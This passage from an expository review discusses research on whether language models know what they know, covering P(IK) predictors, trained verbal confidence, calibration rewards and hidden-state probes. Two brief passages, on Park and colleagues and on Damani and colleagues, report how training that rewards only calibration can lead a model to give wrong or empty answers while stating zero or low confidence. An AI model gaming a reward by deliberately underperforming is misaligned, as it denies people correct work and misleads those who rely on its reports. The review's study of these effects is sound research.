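After trivia training alone, P(IK) already had a high AUC on arithmetic, where it separated known from unknown questions better than it did in trivia. Its calibration was much worse, though, with a Brier score of 0.194, more than four times the same model's score after training on arithmetic. On most of the new tasks, the predicted probabilities were too low.

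The high AUC in arithmetic may not require much self-monitoring, because 7,781 minus 5,071 is obviously harder than 36 plus 32, just as some of Brown's circle displays were obviously harder than others. The difficulty of a story passage is less obvious, and the trivia-trained predictor did little better than chance on these passages. It gave uniformly low probabilities, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always predicted 50%.

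Training on four tasks improved every score, but only the GSM8K result is evidence of better transfer, because the other tasks were now part of the training. The AUC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, which fits Brown's suggestion that varied training makes an uncertainty response more general. However, the extra training included arithmetic, which is similar to GSM8K's maths problems. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores for GSM8K are less informative, because the model failed most of the problems and a predictor could score well just by giving low probabilities.

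Kadavath and colleagues also compared models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models generally transferred better from trivia to arithmetic, stories and Python, with higher AUCs and better calibration. However, larger models can also answer more questions, so the set of questions counted as known changed with model size.

### Adding a source or a hint

In another test, they kept the question the same and changed the information given with it. When they asked the largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, probably because the answer was easier to find in a short article.

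The researchers added part of a worked solution to GSM8K problems as a hint. P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, generally rose as they revealed more of the solution, and more consistently for the predictor trained on four tasks. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower values than correct hints, though they still misled the predictor to some extent. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK), so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the rise with correct hints.

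These tests resemble Templer's, in which a second look at the baited cup changed what a monkey was likely to remember without changing the task. The predictor was trained only on bare questions, so it could not have learned a rule about articles or hints. It also could not have been giving each topic a fixed score. But the article and the hint are public cues, so an observer who read about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame would also expect the model to do better on the question.

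### New subjects and formats

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained similar predictors on six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. Their predictors received the model's answer as well as the question, whereas P(IK) is predicted from the question alone. This changes the task, because a predictor given the answer can compare it with what it has learned about the world.

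The training data contained about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, although training on 1,000 worked almost as well. The researchers tested the predictors on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in its original multiple-choice format and in an open-ended version they made. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the predictors did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects.

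The predictors also transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, although transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended was harder than the reverse. For the harder direction, Kapoor and colleagues had to adjust the model itself, because a small classifier that read the internal activity of an unchanged model did not transfer well. The adjusted models assigned lower confidence to questions with no known answer than untrained methods did.

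Penalising the models for drifting away from their original predictions improved calibration far more than sensitivity. The average ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.108, but the AUC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

To find out what the predictors had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels. A predictor could then learn which questions the model usually got right, but nothing useful about the answers. It still did about as well as the small classifier trained on the original data, but much worse than the full method. Much of the predictors' success therefore came from recognising difficult questions.

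### Larger changes of task and newer models

Most of these transfers were from one kind of exam question to another. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried larger changes in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using Qwen-14B, a model from 2023. The model judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and P(IK) predicted whether that judgment would be right. They trained P(IK) only on ARC, a set of science questions.

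P(IK) reached an AUC of 0.89 on another set of science questions, compared with 0.92 when trained directly on that set. On two reading-comprehension sets, it reached 0.79 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 and 0.88 with direct training. It fell to 0.64 on a commonsense set and to 0.48, slightly below chance, on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Lang and colleagues call the generalisation decent, which is fair for science and reading but not for maths. Even direct training on GSM8K gave an AUC of only 0.69, so it was harder to predict there whether the model knew the answer.

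Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested more recent models. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, a yes-or-no question about whether it knew the answer. They measured sensitivity with a version of *d*′, which is zero when a model answers "yes" equally often for questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong.

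Results from three commercial models show why overall agreement is a poor measure. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, and its yes-or-no responses about whether it knew the answer matched its performance 90.7% of the time. Always responding "yes" would have matched 92.7% of the time. The published percentages imply that it responded "yes" for about 88% of the questions it got wrong. Its *d*′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

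Park and colleagues then trained five small open models by making many slightly altered copies of each and moving the model towards the copies that did best. They rewarded a copy both for right answers and for correctly judging whether it knew the answer, because rewarding only the judgments could teach a model to give wrong answers even when it could give right ones, and to report that it didn't know. The *d*′ of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The share of questions to which it said "yes" rose from about 23% to 71% among those it got right, and from about 15% to 31% among those it got wrong.

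The improvement also carried over to other datasets and to languages other than English. In one test, the researchers taught a model invented facts, then trained it to judge its knowledge of real trivia. The model also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts, although this training had not included them.

Invented facts are useful for this purpose because their difficulty can't be judged from general knowledge, so an observer who didn't know what the researchers had taught the model would have little basis for predicting whether it knew the answer. The model might still recognise an invented name without remembering the fact. That familiarity would be a private cue, but a cruder one than checking whether it could recall the answer.

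### Using another model as the observer

A predictor can transfer well without learning anything specific to its own model. If it has learned that questions about obscure people are hard, it can apply that to new trivia, and its predictions will be right for most other models too. Researchers test for this by training one model to predict another's successes. If the second model is no better at predicting its own successes than the first model is, its private information has given it no measurable advantage, and it may have learned only which questions are hard.

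Kadavath and colleagues trained two language models, A and B, to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. Both had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters, but they had learned from different text. Only A answered 650 of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's.

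General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because both models should then have given the easier set of questions the higher average. But each model had trained on its own record of successes, so it could have learned which topics it was good at, as could an observer with the same record.

In a second test, the researchers therefore trained each model on both records. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) later made the same comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using MMLU questions and newer, larger models. Their main pair was Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same internal width. The table gives the AUC for each target when the predictor starts from the same model and when it starts from the other.

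| Experiment | Target | Predictor sees | Same model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | A | Question | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | B | Question | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama3-70B | Question | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
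| Xiao and colleagues | Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.788 | 0.875 |

When the predictor sees only the question, Kadavath and colleagues' results are very similar to those of Xiao and colleagues. In each experiment, one model had a clear advantage in predicting itself and the other had almost none. But Kadavath and colleagues call their results mixed but encouraging, while Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

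Averaging the advantage over both targets gives a fairer comparison because it cancels the effect of one model being better at predicting everything. The average is about 0.013 in both experiments, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested. With roughly 3,500 test questions, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, so advantages of this size could be due to chance. Even if they are real, they are far too small to explain most of P(IK)'s success.

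When the predictor also sees the answer, a model's average advantage at predicting its own successes disappears. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's successes much better than Llama3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that Mistral 7B also predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did. A model may even be at a disadvantage with its own answers, because whatever led it to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

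### Learning from many models' records

If another model can predict whether a model's answers are correct as well as the model itself can, a predictor might learn more from many models' answers than from one model's. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. It predicted correctness for all eight models more accurately than separate predictors each trained on one model's answers, with an AUC 0.041 higher on average.

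The general predictor could also predict whether answers were correct for models whose answers it wasn't trained on. For Phi-3-mini, it reached an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers. The Qwen3-8B result isn't evidence against self-knowledge, because both predictors started from Qwen3-8B and had the same access to its internal workings. The general predictor was also trained on about eight times as many graded answers.

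The results for the other models are more informative because the predictor had no access to their internal workings. It relied partly on its own knowledge of the subject matter. It apparently needed to know little about which model it was judging. When the researchers hid the wording of the answers and showed only the chosen option, removing the answering model's name reduced the AUC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

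The general predictor also transferred from MMLU to TriviaQA. Its AUC of 0.896 was about the same as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031. As in the 2022 experiment, the change of task hurt calibration most. But this predictor judged other models' answers, so a predictor can have good sensitivity on a new dataset without any self-knowledge.

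### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide self-knowledge. In pairs, the three models they tested were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who knew which questions one model got right could therefore predict another model's results with about 80% accuracy, without knowing anything about that model.

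Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly, using the models' internal activity as they read it. On the full test sets, a model's own activity predicted its correctness no better than another model's activity in most comparisons. On the questions where the models disagreed, its own activity predicted correctness about 5% better for factual questions, across all three models and all three factual datasets, but gave no advantage for maths.

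This figure probably overstates the benefit on ordinary questions. When only one of the two models knows the answer, any sign that the other model knows it is misleading, so the other model's activity is a worse guide than usual. But the benefit would be very unlikely if the activity reflected only the general difficulty of the question. The result is therefore better evidence of model-specific information than the results on the full test sets, although this information adds little to predictions on ordinary questions.

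Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting whether it knows an answer, that advantage might not come from self-monitoring. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related dispute about models that predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself.

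A model might also work out the answer it would give and base its prediction on that. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this self-simulation and accepts that it uses information that isn't available from the prompt. For P(IK), the model would try to retrieve the answer before predicting success, much as Hampton's psychologist searched his memory for the title of Skinner's first book. This would be a private cue, whether or not it counts as introspection.

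In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in other tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the models' behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28. These tests concerned behaviour rather than right and wrong answers, but the results fit Xiao and colleagues' view that a good record matters more than a model's privileged access to itself.

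In the 2022 transfer results, P(IK) trained on trivia had its highest AUC in arithmetic, but Ashuach and colleagues found no model-specific advantage in maths. The transfer that looked most successful may therefore have depended least on self-knowledge, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models and problems were different. Researchers could test this by training two models' predictors on trivia and then giving both models arithmetic problems that only one of them can solve. If each predictor still gave higher values to the problems its own model could solve, something specific to that model would have transferred.

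## Training a language model to state its confidence

A model can state its confidence in its reply, for example by adding "70%" after an answer. Users can see this number, unlike the model's P(IK). Researchers have taught models to do this by training them on examples with suitable confidence levels, and by rewarding them when their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

### An early test with arithmetic

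Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The training questions covered addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences. Each came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to the model's accuracy on that type of question. For example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19% because the model usually got such questions wrong.

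In one version, five first names such as "john" and "sam" stood for the five levels of confidence. GPT-3 did slightly better with these names than with words such as "low" and "high", so it could learn arbitrary symbols for confidence, as Brown's monkeys did with the thumbs-down.

The researchers then tested GPT-3 on two new sets of questions. One set had several right answers per question, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on this set, compared with 21% on the training set, so it had to state higher confidence to stay calibrated. The other set covered multiplication, division, remainders and percentages, and was slightly harder than the training set.

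On the easier set, GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen to suit the training set. GPT-3 was still underconfident, but it had adjusted in the right direction. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. Lin and colleagues describe the transfer as reasonably good on both sets, but these scores support that only for the easier one. The same paper also reports a second pair of scores for GPT-3, 0.290 on the easier set and 0.127 on multiplication and division. With these scores, its lead over the constant falls from 0.121 to 0.051 on the easier set, but it has a small lead of 0.026 on multiplication and division. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain on both sets.

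GPT-3 might have learned a simple rule, such as giving low confidence when the numbers are long. To check this, the researchers trained a small statistical model on three features of each question: the number of digits, the operation and how the numbers were written. In the second set of results, this model scored 0.297 on the questions with several answers, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.290. On multiplication and division it scored 0.177, clearly worse than GPT-3's 0.127.

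This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 relied only on a rule about digits and operations learned in training. But the small model's training data included no multiplication, so it had no way to learn that multiplying is usually harder than adding. GPT-3's pretraining data included a great deal of text about arithmetic, and general knowledge of which problems are hard is still a public cue. The labels also favored such cues, because every question of the same type had the same label.

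### Targets made from repeated answers

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) gave each question its own confidence target. They based the target on self-consistency, the share of a model's answers that agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Their main model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

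1. They asked the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ. Suppose that eight of the ten answers are C. The self-consistency is 0.8, and C becomes the target answer even if it is wrong.
2. They looked up how often the model was right on all questions with a self-consistency of 0.8. On a set of difficult exam questions called MMLU-Pro, this might be only 35%.
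3. They added a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. If it is 0.02, the model learns to write that the answer is C and its confidence score is 0.37.

The repeated sampling was necessary only to prepare the examples. After training, the model gave its answer and confidence in a single reply.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions without the second step, so that the target in the example would be about 0.8 instead of 0.35. The AUC hardly changed, but the ECE was 0.27 higher on average. If greater agreement always means greater accuracy, the second step does not change the order of the targets, and the AUC depends only on order. Leaving out the random number had little effect on either score, but the model then used only 12 different confidence values on trivia questions, instead of 81.

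### Subjects in and outside the training

The researchers trained the model on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (trivia), and held back some questions from each for testing. They also tested it on three sets it had not trained on: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medicine) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). In the table, the results for each familiar set come from a model trained on that set alone, while the results for the new sets come from a model trained on all three familiar sets.

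| Test set | In training? | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

ECE on familiar subjects can fall a lot without the model learning which of its answers are likely to be right. To get a good spread of self-consistency scores, the researchers left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which were mostly the easier ones. On the remaining GSM8K questions, the untrained model was right 21% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 96%. A model could therefore get an ECE near zero just by learning to write "21%" after every answer.

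The rise in AUC is better evidence, because a constant confidence could not produce it. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the questions had not become easier for the model to judge. After training, a single reply gave almost as much information about correctness as ten repeated answers. The self-consistency scores had AUCs of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

On the three new subjects, the AUC rose by only 0.05 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA. The model may have learned to be less confident about everything, since its accuracy on the training sets was only about 20% to 50%. That would help in law, where it was overconfident and right about 60% of the time, but not on TruthfulQA, where it was right about 80% of the time and already fairly well calibrated. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B,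 which the researchers trained in the same way, showed a similar pattern. Its ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.08 on LegalBench but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

Training on a single subject gave more uneven results. GPT-4.1-mini's AUC on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.62 after training on maths, but only to 0.55 after training on trivia. Training on trivia also reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 21% to 6%, so learning to state confidence in one subject can make answers in another less accurate.

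Steyvers and colleagues suggest that varied training transfers better, as may have happened with Brown's monkeys after several tasks. The model results fit this idea but don't test it well, because the three-subject training set had 4,800 examples while the single-subject sets had between 800 and 2,000, and the main tests of transfer used different subjects for the two kinds of training.

They also suggest that the model bases its confidence on how much its own answers vary, which would be a private cue. But the trained model doesn't resample its answers before stating its confidence. It might have learned which kinds of questions tend to produce varied answers, and another model could learn that too. Training a different model on the same targets, as researchers did with P(IK), would test this.

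### Rating one answer and choosing between two questions

A model with a general sense of its own uncertainty should be able to use it for more than one kind of judgment. Steyvers and colleagues therefore trained other copies of the model to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. After choosing, the model answered both questions. The training target was the question with the higher self-consistency, so both kinds of training used the same scores.

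The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on the three new subjects. For numerical ratings, the score is the usual AUC. For choices, it is the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with higher self-consistency, so chance is again 0.5.

| Judgment tested | Test set | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to choose | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
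| Rating | MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating | LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Choice | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choice | MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Choice | LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training the model on one judgment, either rating its answers or choosing between questions, did not improve the other. Training on both gave the best score in every row. However, a model trained on both may have seen more than twice as many examples as one trained only to rate, so the benefit may not have come from the variety of judgments.

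Training Llama-3.1-70B on one judgment also did not transfer to the other. Joint training again produced better ratings than training on ratings alone, with an average AUC 0.03 higher. But it produced worse choices than training on choices alone, averaging 0.66 compared with 0.69, though both were better than the untrained model's average of about 0.57.

### Whether the format explains the failure

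Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two judgments as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. A simpler explanation is that the model has one signal but hasn't learned to express it in a format missing from its training. An animal could fail a transfer test for the same reason.

The model's difficulty went beyond producing the right kind of response. The researchers restricted its output to valid forms, so it always gave a number or picked one of the two questions. The untrained model also chose better than chance on all three new subjects, so it could follow the request at least roughly.

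GPT-4.1-mini could still have improved in a way that its confidence ratings didn't show. Before training, it gave most answers a confidence of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, and training it to choose between questions did nothing to discourage this. On GSM8K, its ECE after this training was 0.74, almost the same as before, so it was still giving very high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. If nearly all the ratings fall on three values, many right and wrong answers will have the same rating, and the AUC can't rise much even if the model has become better at judging its chances of being right.

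This can't explain the failure in the other direction, since choosing between two questions doesn't require a range of numbers. But in that case the tasks differed in timing as well as format. The model gave its rating after answering, but had to choose between questions before answering either. The two monkeys in Morgan and colleagues' study faced a similar change, and only one adapted immediately.

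The main tests also changed the subject and the judgment together. A model trained to choose between trivia, maths and exam questions had to rate its answers in medicine or law. Some transfer appeared when the subjects stayed the same. After training on choices, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC for ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.55 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. After training on ratings, only its choices between maths problems clearly improved, from 0.61 to 0.66. Llama showed no consistent transfer even in familiar subjects. The results are therefore weak evidence for a shared signal, though they do count against a complete separation between the two judgments in GPT-4.1-mini.

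Another result suggests that a model can have useful information and not use it when choosing between questions. Steyvers and colleagues also measured how often the model picked the question it got right when it got only one of a pair right. On TruthfulQA, the version trained to rate its answers did so only 44% of the time. Its ratings on the same set had an AUC of 0.73, so always picking the higher-rated question would have been right in about 73% of such pairs. The two figures come from different samples of pairs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model without this training had a similar gap, at 47% and 0.67, so the training did not create the problem.

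Work on models' internal activity may explain the failed transfer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that training a model to state calibrated confidence mainly affects its late stages of processing. It suggests that the uncertainty signal is already present after pretraining, and that the training improves how the model converts it into a stated number. If so, a model could have one signal and still need separate training to express it as a rating and as a choice. The failed transfer would then show that these two conversions are separate, not that the model monitors its uncertainty in two ways.

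Format in the narrow sense is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the evidence for two separate uncertainty signals is weak. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether joint training improves how well the model represents uncertainty, how well it expresses it, or both.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. After training the model to rate its answers from 0 to 1, the experimenter could ask for a letter grade instead, which changes only the format. In another test, the model could answer both questions before choosing between them, which removes the difference in timing. If the model did well with letter grades but still chose badly after answering, the idea of two routines would be much more plausible.

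### A reward for accuracy and calibration

To fine-tune a model on examples, researchers must decide in advance how confident it should be. *ConfTuner* argues that training on rough estimates of this confidence has limited effectiveness and doesn't generalise well. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such targets. The model tries many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards.

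The usual reward in this kind of training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by guessing confidently. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 20% confidence, a wrong answer earns only −0.04.

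If the model's real chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model earns the most on average by stating its real chance of success. If that chance is 60%, it earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.27 by stating 90%. A model that states its real chance earns *p*² on average, which increases with *p*, so it earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

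Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for calibrated confidence, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct.

### Results on unseen datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write out its reasoning, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it, and then state its confidence. They trained one version on maths problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

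The table compares the combined reward with the usual reward for accuracy alone. It also includes a classifier, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right. The figures for unseen data are averages over six datasets for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on maths.

| Training data | Method | AUC, familiar data | AUC, unseen data | ECE, familiar data | ECE, unseen data |
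|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Combined reward | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Untrained | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Maths | Accuracy reward | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths | Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
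| Maths | Combined reward | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After training on HotpotQA with the combined reward, the model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on unseen datasets as on HotpotQA. Its calibration was worse on the unseen datasets, with expected calibration error rising from 0.03 to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high. P(IK) had a similar problem when it was trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

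The model could have learned during training to lower its confidence whenever a paragraph was missing. This public cue is of little use in the unseen datasets, which included maths problems and trivia questions without any paragraphs. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the model learned something more general than how to spot missing evidence.

The separate classifier transferred much less well. After training on maths, its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, close to chance. Damani and colleagues suggest that the combined reward may have done better because the model can reason about its uncertainty in words, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve, and can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging its answers.

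When the trained model was told to leave out the written discussion of its uncertainty, its ECE on unseen datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the separate classifier's 0.24. The discussion therefore seems to account for much of the model's calibration advantage over the classifier. It was much less useful without the new reward. Asking the accuracy-trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

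In another of their experiments, a formatting habit affected the results of a transfer test. Before the reinforcement learning on maths, they trained one version of the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. On unseen datasets, this version had an AUC of 0.66, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra training. It often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. When the researchers added a warning about this to the prompt, accuracy rose to 49.8% and the AUC fell to 0.62. Some of the model's apparent skill at detecting errors may have come from these misplaced numbers, which are easy to recognise as wrong.

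No experiment here compared rewards and examples on the same model and questions, so it is hard to say whether rewards transfer better. Damani and colleagues improved AUC on unseen data from 0.54 to 0.68, a much larger gain than the 0.05 that Steyvers and colleagues found. But Steyvers and colleagues' model, GPT-4.1-mini, started with a higher AUC, and both methods ended with an average AUC of about 0.7 and an ECE of about 0.2 on new subjects.

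### Tests on other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models. On unseen datasets, the combined reward gave OLMo-2-7B an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the accuracy reward. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62. The combined reward also lowered the ECE on unseen datasets from 0.48 to 0.20 in OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.17 in Qwen3.

Both models had an AUC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA itself, lower than on the unseen datasets. This is probably because right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart in the other datasets, rather than because training on HotpotQA helped more with other tasks than with HotpotQA. Comparing a trained model with other models on the same unseen questions is therefore more informative than comparing its own scores across datasets.

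*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a later method also improved calibration in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, without reducing accuracy, after both were trained on the same set of maths problems. The method can therefore work across model families and sizes, but this result does not show whether one model's confidence transfers from maths to other subjects.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can also only reward confidence levels that the model actually produces. If a model writes "95%" after almost every answer, it rarely tries a low number and has little chance to learn when a low number would earn more reward. The monkeys that nearly always bet high likewise seldom found out what a low bet would have earned. The paper's solution is to change the model's usual range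 of confidence with supervised examples first, and only then to use rewards.

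## Probes that read correctness from a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain useful information about whether its answer is right, even when its stated confidence is inaccurate. Researchers can avoid relying on stated confidence by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from that activity.

### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's activity at a token is a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Building and testing a linear probe takes four steps.

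1. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
2. Have the model answer many questions, record the hidden state at that layer and token each time, and label each answer right or wrong.
3. Find a direction in the space of hidden states along which right and wrong answers differ.
4. For the transfer test, keep that direction fixed and use it to score answers from another dataset.

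The simplest way to do the third step is to subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. If *w* is the difference and *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new hidden state *h* is (*h* − *m*)·*w*/‖*w*‖. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit the labels.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. A probe's score could be the first number minus 2, with positive scores labelled right. In a second dataset, the averages might be (2, 3) for right answers and (2, 1) for wrong ones. The old probe would do no better than chance, although a new probe could easily separate the answers using the second number. In a third dataset, the averages might be (5, 1) and (4, 1). The old probe would still rank right answers above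 wrong ones, but nearly every score would be positive, so a cut-off at zero would label almost every answer right.

If a probe transfers to a very different task, right and wrong answers must differ along the same direction in both tasks. This doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it answers. It also doesn't show that the direction reflects a private cue, because hidden states also carry information about the question's length, topic and wording. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will work, but prompt length alone gives 0.657.

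### Probing the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activity at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, using the difference between the average activity for questions the model answered correctly and the average for those it answered incorrectly, and chose the layer that worked best on that dataset. They then tested the probe on people's birth years, the countries of cities, simple arithmetic, Olympic gold medals and GSM8K maths problems.

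The table gives the AUC for each model. The last row is the average AUC for a classifier whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model.

| Model (layer used) | TriviaQA (familiar) | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (14) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (76) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
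| Qwen 2.5 7B (22) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B (44) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B (16) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B (18) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Text classifier, average | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

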